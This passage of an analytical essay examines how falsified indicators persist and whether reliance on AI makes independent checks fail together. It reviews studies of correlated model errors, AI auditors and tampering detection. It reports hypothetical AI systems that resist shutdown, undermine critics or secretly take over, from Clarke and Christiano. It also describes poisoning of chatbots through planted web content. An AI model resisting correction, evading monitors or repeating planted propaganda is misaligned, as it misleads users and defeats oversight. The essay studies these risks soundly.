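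Short-term incentives can keep people using a measure they know is bad. Clarke gives the example of a police chief who realises that minimising reported crime is doing harm. If the chief changes course alone, the department's recorded crime will rise and the chief's career will suffer. An honest bank had the same problem in 2008, because it would have looked weaker than fifteen banks understating their rates. A Greek government that reported its full deficit faced immediate pressure to cut spending, while one that hid it could leave the problem to its successor.

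Clarke uses "regulatory capture" to mean that people who benefit from the system resist attempts to restrain it, for example by lobbying. Banks needed to do very little lobbying over LIBOR, because their own trade body, the British Bankers' Association, ran the benchmark. In the Greek case, national governments limited the powers of Eurostat, the office that checked their figures. They may have been protecting their independence rather than false figures, but Eurostat still had too little access.

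When it is unclear whether things have got worse, everyone else has a reason to wait. Clarke points out that it is easier to argue from clear measurements than from a vague sense that something is wrong, so a system that improves the measurements is easier to defend. Greece's accounts contained honest errors and poor bookkeeping as well as deliberate misreporting, and the Commission had trouble separating them. Even after the figures were corrected, prosecutors could present the true deficit as the false one. In the LIBOR case, the law was still in dispute long after the settlements. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of the trader Tom Hayes because the judge should have let the jury decide whether his bank's submissions were genuine.

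LIBOR is the clearest example of dependence. By 2012 hardly anyone defended the way banks had set it, but lenders and borrowers could not do without it until they had changed their contracts. Clarke compares a society's dependence on AI with its dependence on electricity. If research showed that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would try to modify the grid or dispute the research, but they probably would not switch the grid off. Greece is a weaker example of dependence. Eurostat had no other source for the Greek deficit, but Greece could report its deficit honestly without disrupting anything except its own finances.

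People could also become more dependent on AI than on a benchmark, because they might lose the skills needed to do without it. Clarke expects that if AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would close most medical and law schools to save money.

Neither case shows the fifth mechanism. People in Greece opposed the corrected figures, and bankers had reason to oppose an inquiry, but the deficit figure and the average of sixteen rates had no goals and could not themselves resist correction. Clarke thinks AI systems might resist it. Systems trained to keep people's reported sense of security high would have a reason to prevent being switched off, because that figure would then fall. He expects narrow systems to manage only small deceptions, but thinks more general ones might distract their opponents with other issues, cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine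 the leaders of a campaign against them.

His historical precedent for such opposition is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes traded land for guns and tools, partly because tribes without guns were defenceless against those that had them. Trade made them richer at first, but once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war to keep and extend their control. The example shows how a helpful newcomer can become impossible to remove, but these newcomers were people with armies and a government, so it is not evidence that AI systems would behave in the same way.

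Rohin Shah, who disputed Clarke's view of how easily AI tampering could be caught, largely agreed with him on this question. In a comment on Clarke's post, he said dependence and opposition were the main reasons he expected societies to get stuck, with the other three less important but still relevant. LIBOR partly supports him, since dependence kept the benchmark in use for a decade after the other obstacles had weakened. But it also shows that people can end their dependence if they build an alternative, set a deadline and change the law where contracts can't be rewritten, as the US Congress did in 2022. Greece's delay was due more to the mechanisms Shah considers less important.

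### When exposure is enough

An optimist can reply that exposure did a lot of good in all these cases. Argentines added back roughly the ten points their government had taken off reported inflation, Greece's deficit figures were corrected within about a year of the 2009 election, and LIBOR has been discontinued.

Investors could have tried the Argentines' method on Greece. In 2004 Greece revised its reported deficits for the previous four years upward by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Adding 2.4 points to the deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP reported for 2008 would have given 7.4, close to the 7.7 that Greece admitted in October 2009, although the Commission warned that this figure could rise further. But adding 2.4 points to the 3.7 per cent forecast for 2009 would have given 6.1, far below the eventual 15.4. Correcting for past lies works only if both the size of the lies and the state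 of the economy stay much the same.

Discounting a tampered figure helps only people who are free to use their own estimate. Argentine workers could ignore the official price index when they negotiated their pay. But a homeowner whose mortgage rate followed LIBOR had to pay what the contract specified, even if newspapers were right that banks were misreporting their borrowing costs.

An official figure changes only if somebody with the power to change it gains from doing so. In 2005 the EU's governments had little reason to give Eurostat more access, because Greece's deficit looked like Greece's problem. By January 2010 the deficit threatened the whole euro area, and the Commission was preparing to ask again for audit powers, EUobserver reported. In February the Commission also began legal action over Greece's duty to report reliable figures, according to European Sources Online. Governments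 amended the rules in July (European Parliament, 2011), two months after agreeing to lend Greece tens of billions of euros.

Clarke suggests preparing for such moments by describing in advance what the early warnings would look like and setting up institutions likely to act on them. Those institutions would need people who can still produce the figure honestly. Bevacqua knew how to rebuild Argentina's price index, and Georgiou knew how to compile a deficit. If a society let those skills disappear because AI systems did the work, it could learn that a figure was false and have nobody who could produce a correct one.

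## Does reliance on AI make separate sources fail together?

Reliance on AI could weaken a society's protection against tampering long before anyone has to produce a corrected figure. Newspapers, pollsters, auditors and statistics offices make different mistakes, partly because different people do the work in different ways. If they all handed the work to AI systems that made the same mistakes, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it is now. How much weaker depends on how much of the work AI does and how similar the systems' mistakes are.

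### AI in the news

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online that summer. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent as wholly or partly AI-written. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but an independent test had found that it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand human-written texts. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector gave the same result for 98 per cent of those Pangram classed as human-written but only 78 per cent of those it classed as AI-written, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

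The flagged articles were mostly in smaller papers. In papers with a circulation above 100,000, 1.7 per cent of articles were flagged, compared with 9.3 per cent in the rest. For articles in languages other than English, mainly Spanish, the rate was 31 per cent. Small papers matter for cross-checks because they are often the only ones that report on a particular police force or hospital. If a police force used Hobson's longer crime forms, a local reporter might be the first to notice that people were still being robbed. However, only 5.2 per cent of stories about crime and the law were flagged, compared with 16.1 per cent of those about science and technology.

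These rates measure how often AI wrote the text, not how often it gathered the facts. If a reporter spends a day at the courthouse and lets AI write the article, the newspaper is as independent a source as before. If a reporter rewrites an AI summary by hand, Pangram would probably miss it. But AI does seem to have added false claims. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41 per cent of the articles that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. Readers rarely know which articles to distrust, because only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

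AI can also hide disagreements between newspapers, because a reader who asks an AI assistant about the news may see only one summary of them all. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. In 31 per cent, the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, which makes it harder for readers to compare the originals.

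Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any of the other three assistants, so asking a second assistant would often have helped. The EBU and BBC also saw improvements since an earlier BBC study, although they could not compare the results directly. Few people depended on assistants for news in 2025, when 7 per cent of people who followed the news online used them for it, as did 15 per cent of those under 25.

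### Polls, audits and official figures

The share of newspaper articles written by AI is a poor guide to how much the sources behind most indicators rely on AI. Inflation rates come from price collectors and statisticians, and company profit figures come from accountants and auditors. These people may use AI much more or much less than local reporters do. The risk also depends on what they use it for. A statistics office runs little risk of a false total by using AI to draft press releases, but using AI to decide which purchases count as food could introduce the same error into every figure that depends on food prices.

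Opinion polls have a different weakness, because AI systems could fill in the questionnaires. Suppose half the public approves of the government, but 50 of the 1,000 forms in an online poll come from AI systems that all answer "approve". The poll will show 52.5 per cent approval. Collecting 10,000 forms won't correct this if AI still fills in one form in twenty, and neither will a second company's poll with the same share of AI responses.

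Different AI systems may give similar wrong answers, which would harm a poll more than if their errors differed. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared how much importance people in nine countries gave to 11 aspects of their culture, such as art and architecture, with how much Gemini, GPT and Claude expected them to give. The three models misjudged people in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.97 between their errors. If these models had answered a poll in place of people, switching from one model to another would hardly have changed the result.

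### The same wrong answers

The largest study of whether AI models share mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

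Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. Accurate models from different companies also agreed more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Some of the agreement above chance, the gap between 33 and 60 per cent, has nothing to do with AI. People who write exams try to make at least one wrong option tempting, and human candidates who don't know the answer also tend to choose it.

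Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgement affects job applicants when 20 firms with the same vacancy each interview the quarter of applicants they rank highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75^20 chance, or about 0.3 per cent, of getting no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. For the rest, applying to the other 19 firms would have given little protection against one firm's misjudgement. Likewise, an exporter's false figures would go undetected if every customs office overlooked the same thing.

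Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this similarity changes as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers had to remove that agreement. The basic calculation is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they are in fact right or wrong together on 91 per cent, their agreement is 9 percentage points above the expected level, out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

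One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for seven models that made simulated trading decisions. If the trend continues, AI will make fewer mistakes as it improves, but those mistakes will be harder to catch by asking another AI.

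### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the apparent similarity between models could arise because some questions are hard for all of them, just as two students can both miss the hardest exam question without copying. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The three researchers reanalysed the same two sets of answers with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

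But the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it will rate the questions in it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, those models looked almost independent of one another. Their similarity showed up as the researchers added models from other companies that could answer some of the same questions. The correction may therefore hide shared flaws as well as remove false signs of them, and the researchers say they can't tell which happened in their main result.

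If every AI system misses a falsified invoice, someone relying on several sources is misled whether the systems share a flaw or the invoice is simply hard to detect. The explanation matters when choosing a remedy. Buying a system from another company may help with a flaw in one company's training, but an invoice that no system can detect as false has to be checked another way, such as by visiting the warehouse.

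It also matters whether people would have made the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from events that surprised everyone. If two sensible forecasters give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 80 points in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference between people and AI is uncertain.

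### Do newer models still err alike?

Tests on newer models have found similar results to the 2025 studies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs with a reference verdict. Each model was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as 1.4 independent sources.

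Taking the three models from different companies gave little protection. Among the six leading models the researchers tested, those from different companies were about as alike as three versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair, as measured by how weaker models performed, hardly changed the correlation. Combining strong and weak models helped more. The correlation between a leading model and a small, freely available one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8.

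However, the more varied group's majority verdict was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. Someone who wants a single good answer may therefore reasonably choose similar but accurate systems, but a system that errs for different reasons is more useful for exposing a falsehood.

Wrong reference verdicts could explain part of the correlation. Suppose the reference is wrong for 4 pairs in every 100, all three models judge those pairs correctly, and each model makes independent mistakes on 4 of the other 96. Each model will appear to err 8 times in 100, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.48 even though they made their real mistakes independently. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference verdicts had little effect for a group of ten weaker judges. The effect could be much larger for models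 that appear to err only 8 times in 100.

Other recent studies had similar results on different tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, a task closer to what statisticians do. The table shows the same formula applied to each study.

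| Study | AI systems | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judgements from small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

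Using models from different developers still adds some independence. In the estimation study, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them count as only 1.1 independent answers. Newer evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 62 tasks. Eight made very similar errors, with a correlation of 0.90, but the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. This suggests that, contrary to what one would expect from Goel and colleagues, accurate models don't always converge, though a correlation between two models that make few errors can be mostly noise.

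### Similar wording

Models can also give similar responses that aren't wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were, on a scale where identical responses score 1. Responses from different models to the same prompt had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Many models compared time to a river, and two Alibaba models produced the same motto word for word.

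Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same prompt will look somewhat alike. Jiang and colleagues had compared such answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which look very different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. But neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, and those might also mention rivers often.

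Even if the effect is real, it has limited bearing on false figures, because articles that use the same metaphor can still report independently collected facts. But similar wording could make it harder to notice when articles share one origin, since repeated phrases would no longer be a reliable sign of copying.

### When every model is wrong

A correlation describes pairs of sources, but a false figure goes undetected only if every source misses it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of shared failure directly by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would have been only about 2.3 per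 cent.

The pairwise correlation ρ doesn't determine how often three or more sources fail together. Three sources might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. But it could also be that all three are wrong a quarter of the time, and exactly one is wrong the rest of the time, with each source equally likely to be the one. Each source is still wrong half the time, and any two are still wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent sources would be, but all three fail together twice as often.

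Joint failure depended heavily on the form of the question. On multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed the same one, but with dozens of models choosing among four options, at least one is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options and asked for a free answer, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 per cent. A panel of AI judges graded the free answers, so shared errors among the judges may have affected that result. Still, the contrast suggests that multiple-choice studies make joint failure look rarer than it would be in ordinary use, where a statistics office estimating inflation, for example, has no list of answers to choose from.

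One correct model among 67 is also of little use to people who don't know which one it is. The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, while 94.8 per cent were solved by at least one model. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four automatic ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and they did almost no better than using the best overall model every time. A society could therefore have a source that reports the truth and still not meet the condition of belief, one of the four conditions for protection.

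However, models that are all wrong may still disagree. If 67 models give 67 different totals for the same column of figures, everyone can see that something has gone wrong. The problem would be hidden only if the models agreed on one false answer, but Chen's count includes both kinds of case.

### Content planted for AI to find

Shared errors can also help someone who wants to deceive. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that AI models wrote in the programming language Rust. The models sometimes referred to modules that don't exist, and about 55 per cent of these invented modules appeared in the output of more than one model. Where anyone can publish software under one of these names, an attacker could do so once and reach users of several models.

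Someone can also try to create a shared error by changing the text that the models use. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that publish no original material, only copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them; one site that The Decoder looked up had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

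This puzzled researchers, since propaganda normally needs an audience. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the non-profit American Sunlight Project suggest that the intended audience may be AI models. They call the technique "LLM (large language model) grooming". If it works, the network is tampering with chatbots without breaking into any company's computers, because the companies' systems collect text from the web, where the network publishes.

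In March 2025 NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. When asked about 15 false stories that the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of their answers. NewsGuard chose questions about known falsehoods, so the result doesn't show how often people get Russian propaganda when they ask about other things. Meduza left out this context and reported the figure as a third of the chatbots' responses, which makes the effect sound far larger.

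Some researchers think such reports overstate the threat. They argue that a chatbot searching the web for an obscure rumour may find only the network's pages, and repeat the falsehood, because no reliable outlet has covered it. More reliable coverage of neglected subjects would then do more good than a campaign against grooming. If they are right, planted content would also have a limited effect on major indicators. A chatbot looking up the national inflation rate would find thousands of pages that give the published figure, but it might find only planted pages about conditions in one small town.

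The remedy also depends on how the falsehood reached the chatbot. If the chatbot found it by searching the web, the company that runs the chatbot can block the sites, and the next answer will improve. If the falsehood was in the training data, it may persist until the company retrains or corrects the model. It usually isn't possible to tell which happened from the chatbot's answers alone.

The average of 33 per cent does not show whether the ten chatbots repeat the same stories, which matters most for whether they fail together. If each chatbot independently had a one-in-three chance of repeating any story, all ten would repeat a given story only about once in 59,000 tries, and someone who consulted several would soon see them disagree. If instead all ten repeated the same 5 of the 15 stories and rejected the other 10, the average would still be 33 per cent, but consulting more chatbots would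 never help.

### What this implies for ρ and c

The studies of newer models suggest that when AI systems replace people as sources, ρ could rise from perhaps 0.2 to somewhere above 0.5. At 0.56, the correlation between the three leading models, 100 sources would count as 1.8 instead of 4.8. But few sources rely on AI completely. Suppose that AI causes a tenth of the variance in each source's errors, that the AI errors have a correlation of 0.56, and that the human errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and none with the AI errors. The overall correlation is then

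0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.236,

and the 100 sources count as 4.1. That is a modest loss, because the human sources already shared many of their mistakes.

The same tenth would do much more damage to sources that had been independent. Their correlation would rise from 0 to 0.056, and 100 of them would count as about 15. Light use of AI therefore does the most damage where sources are most independent, as with foreign customs offices that have never shared staff, software or data. If they all adopted AI for one small part of their work, they would lose most of the advantage of having so many offices, even though few people would think of them as relying on AI.

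Chen's results are the nearest evidence for c, the chance that something blinds every source at once. His rates ranged from zero on multiple-choice science questions to 12.7 per cent on the same kind of questions without answer options. These rates can't simply replace c in a calculation about falsified statistics, because test-makers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, whereas much of the work in a statistics office is routine. A statistician can also ask for a missing document or telephone a shop, which a model answering a test question can't do.

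The errors in these studies were also unintentional, and may not help someone who wants a particular false figure. A high ρ on test questions is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would falsify records together. But a falsifier doesn't need the models to cooperate. Anyone who can query the same models can privately test forged invoices until one gets past all of them, then use it. This would make c higher for deliberate forgeries than for the random errors researchers have measured.

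Competition between developers limits the damage only if customers use different systems and compare the results. Chen could test models from 21 developers, but a ministry, its auditor and the newspaper that covers them might all choose the same one because it is the best. To measure c for something like a price index, researchers would have to carefully falsify some of the receipts, rent records and scanner data, give the same set to systems from several companies, and count how often every system accepted the same false total.

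## Would AI watchers add independent scrutiny?

AI systems that make the same mistakes are poor substitutes for independent sources, but they could be useful observers because they can compare records that nobody has time to read. Ten thousand indicators form about 50 million pairs. An analyst who compared one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to compare them all.

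The extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients suggests what more reading of company files could achieve. An AI system could read these files every month without waiting for a scandal, and it has no career to lose by reporting what it finds. Of the four conditions for protection, AI watchers would help most directly with notice.

Researchers already use AI this way, as Russell and colleagues did with newspaper articles. They also use it to find papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers, then used it to screen cancer research published between 1999 and 2024.

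The model looks for papers that read like known fakes, so it can flag an honest scientist who writes in the same formulaic way. It learned only from paper mills already caught, so it might miss one with a different style.

### Can AI spot false accounts?

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested how well language models check company accounts. Panda took the accounts of 43 large American companies and made faulty copies by changing one number, for example so that the cash in the balance sheet no longer matched the cash flow statement. The main test compared 43 clean sets of accounts with 62 that contained an error a reader could detect. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model wrongly flagged 95 to 100 per cent of the clean accounts.

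The prompt may explain part of this failure, because it listed accounting relationships to check that may not hold for innocent reasons. For instance, a company's profit differs from the change in its retained earnings if it has paid dividends. One model did far better, finding every error and flagging no clean accounts. When Panda rounded the figures to make them more realistic, the model still raised no false alarms but found only 79 per cent of the errors.

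False alarms were much rarer in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of older models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 seldom flagged error-free statements and were good at noticing when a statement didn't match the transactions behind it. They were much worse at identifying the type of error and correcting it. These models could see the transactions, which readers of a company's published accounts can't.

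*AuditCopilot* (2025) compared several ways of finding suspicious entries in artificial bookkeeping data. Traditional tests wrongly flagged 942 entries. Isolation Forest, an older machine learning method that looks for records unlike the rest, wrongly flagged 169. The best language model, Mistral-8B, wrongly flagged only 12. GPT-5-mini caught every suspicious entry but wrongly flagged 466 others.

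The language models depended heavily on the older method, however, because its results were part of their input. Without those results, false alarms from another model, Gemma-7B, rose from 32 to 1,973. An auditor who ran both Isolation Forest and a language model would therefore have much less than two independent checks.

Real fraudsters also try to make their figures agree. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from real company reports and SEC enforcement cases. In one task, a model has to decide whether managers explained their company's results honestly or, for example, credited customer demand when the company had recorded sales too early. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all had trouble with the test, even though this task gave them corrected figures that nobody would have had during the fraud.

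The test may also overstate how well AI detects fraud. Liu and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to help select and classify the cases, so they may have left out frauds that such models don't recognise. And the SEC had already uncovered all the cases.

### A hundred alarms for each false report

Even a very accurate watcher will raise mostly false alarms if false reports are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million reports are false, and that a watcher catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 99 false reports and 9,999 true ones, so only about 1 in 100 of its alarms will be right.

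Such a watcher could still save investigators a lot of work. If each alarm takes two hours to check, ten people could check all of them in a year, while checking all million reports would take 1,000 people. But if the watcher published its alarms directly, the public would hear about 100 false accusations for every true one and would probably stop listening. A government that had falsified its inflation rate could then dismiss the accusation as another mistake.

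A second watcher could recheck the alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and investigators act only when both flag a report. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag an honest report is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between leading models. Their task was different, but the figure shows how much the result can change.

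| Watchers that must agree | False reports caught | Honest reports flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Two, with independent errors | 98 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.56 | 99 | 5,643 | 1 in 58 |

If the two watchers' errors are independent, the second removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, but if their errors are correlated, it removes less than half and investigators still have thousands of honest reports to clear. A different kind of check, such as sending an inspector to a warehouse, may therefore be more useful than a second AI system, even if the inspector is less accurate overall.

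The tests on company accounts are too small to show whether any model would do as well as the watcher in this example. The best model that Panda tested flagged none of 43 clean accounts. But a model that wrongly flagged one honest report in 15 would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result, and it would flag almost 67,000 honest reports in a million. A tester would need about 30,000 clean accounts and no false alarms to show with the same confidence that a model's false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000.

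Error rates can be much lower on some tasks, such as detecting AI-written text with Pangram. Testers can easily collect texts they know people wrote. Collecting company accounts that are certainly honest is much harder, because most corporate fraud probably goes undetected.

Knowing that a figure is unusual also doesn't tell us why it is. Hospital monitors have the same problem, according to *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), which cites false-alarm rates of up to 86 per cent in intensive care. A strange reading could mean that the patient is getting worse, a sensor has come loose, or an attacker has changed the data. Similarly, a sudden fall in recorded burglaries could mean fewer burglaries, a fault in the police database, or tampering.

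Identifying an attack requires knowing whether the alarm would have sounded without it. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* makes this possible by adding attacks to real recordings and keeping the originals. Someone checking police figures has no unaltered copy to compare them with.

A watcher can avoid some false alarms by investigating before it reports. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a proposal for AI systems that report wrongdoing, gives the example of an assistant that notices a suspicious change to software tests. The assistant doesn't file a report because it finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a written record explains the reason, and better tests have replaced the old ones. This is sensible if the records are genuine. But if the people who changed the tests could also forge the approval and the explanation, the assistant would need evidence that they didn't control.

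### Rewarding an inspector

Competition between AI systems could give some of them a reason to expose the others. In Christiano's 2021 story, machines secretly take over every camera. A reader asked in the comments why an inspector AI wouldn't expose the takeover for a large reward. The takeover has to be flawless, so one successful informer could stop it.

Christiano agreed that exposure would work if people could understand the evidence. In that case they wouldn't need AI systems to turn against one another, because they could train some to explain the risks. In his story, though, the plan looks harmless even after someone has pointed out every possible catch. It might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on computer systems that interact in ways people can't understand. Testing it by simulation or experiment might be too expensive.

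The inspector's incentives depend on this difference. Suppose it earns 10 points when people confirm a warning and loses 1 when they refute it. If people can check its warnings, it does best by reporting real problems. If they can't, they have to treat true and false warnings alike. Rewarding both would produce watchdogs that always raise the alarm, like those in Christiano's story, and rewarding neither would give the inspector no reason to report anything.

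People can usually understand evidence about the figures societies rely on today. If an AI inspector claims that a shipment never existed, it can name the port and the warehouse, and someone can go and check. People would find it much harder to judge a claim that an automated factory has overvalued parts it makes for other automated factories. The inspector argument is therefore fairly strong now, but it would weaken if fewer people understood what the economy was producing.

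Christiano said the lack of understandable evidence was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations. He expected events to become too hard to understand eventually, but even under the story's other assumptions, he thought AI systems would probably have time to help solve the underlying problem first.

### Learning from botched tampering

Ideally, a watcher could recognise successful tampering without first being given confirmed examples. Roger and colleagues tested this with their 2023 benchmark for Redwood Research, which includes the diamond in the vault. They divided the cases into a trusted set, simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an untrusted set, in which some measurements were false but the detector had no labels showing which.

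The diamond data had 5,000 trusted training cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted cases, all three checks passed although the diamond was gone. In another 15 per cent, the checks disagreed. The method that worked best on most of the data used these disagreements:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from a description of what happened.
2. Collect the trusted cases, which contain no tampering, and the untrusted cases whose measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with them.
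3. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the numbers inside the language model.
4. Use the probe on cases where every measurement looks good, to separate real successes from fakes.

A detector trained on botched tampering might also catch successful tampering that the measurements don't reveal, if the two look alike inside the model. For societal tampering, the detector would learn from cases like Argentina, where the consumer price index and the GDP deflator contradicted each other, and then look for similar signs in cases where all the figures agree.

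Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The results varied across their four sets of data:

- On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simplest approaches. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the right answers.
- On stories about an AI system that had to reach a profit target, and sometimes faked bank records instead, the probe did best but was far from perfect.
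- On an artificial task about rewriting text, the probe beat the simplest approaches but remained well below the detector trained on the right answers.
- On computer programs that passed their tests but were wrong, no method did better than the simplest approaches.

In the last two sets, failed tampering never left strong evidence, which may be why the methods did worse. All four sets were also much simpler than real tampering. Because Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the examples in advance, no AI system was trying to avoid the detector.

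Few researchers took up the benchmark. One who had used it later wrote in a review that its paper had only two citations, and doubted that people could build reliable, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. Redwood moved on to other work. Daniels-Koch guessed in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, that this was because Redwood had found a more promising approach, lost confidence in this one, or thought another group was already covering it.

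Related research has had trouble building fair tests. In one experiment in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a detector had to notice when a language model was behaving abnormally. It could get a perfect score just by looking for the name "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt, so the researchers replaced each name with a varied set of similar ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the models trained to lie for tests of AI lie detectors could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which made earlier results hard to interpret. The institute built 13 models whose hidden beliefs it could verify.

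Daniels-Koch also describes how tampering detection might be used at close to the scale of a society. People would choose many signs that things are going well, such as self-reported happiness and good news. An AI system would predict how a proposed action would affect these signs, and a detector would check whether any predicted improvement came from tampering. Developers would reward only actions that improved the signs without tampering.

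One reply to Daniels-Koch pointed out that such predictions would miss harm that appears only after the period they cover and harm that people could never understand. The detector would also fail to flag gaming, because the signs would be accurate.

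## Can detection keep up with decisions made by AI?

A correct warning protects people only if somebody acts on it before the harm is done. If investigators take three months to confirm that a figure is false, that may be soon enough for a ministry that uses it once a year, but it is much too slow for software that uses it a thousand times a day.

### Lag and tempo

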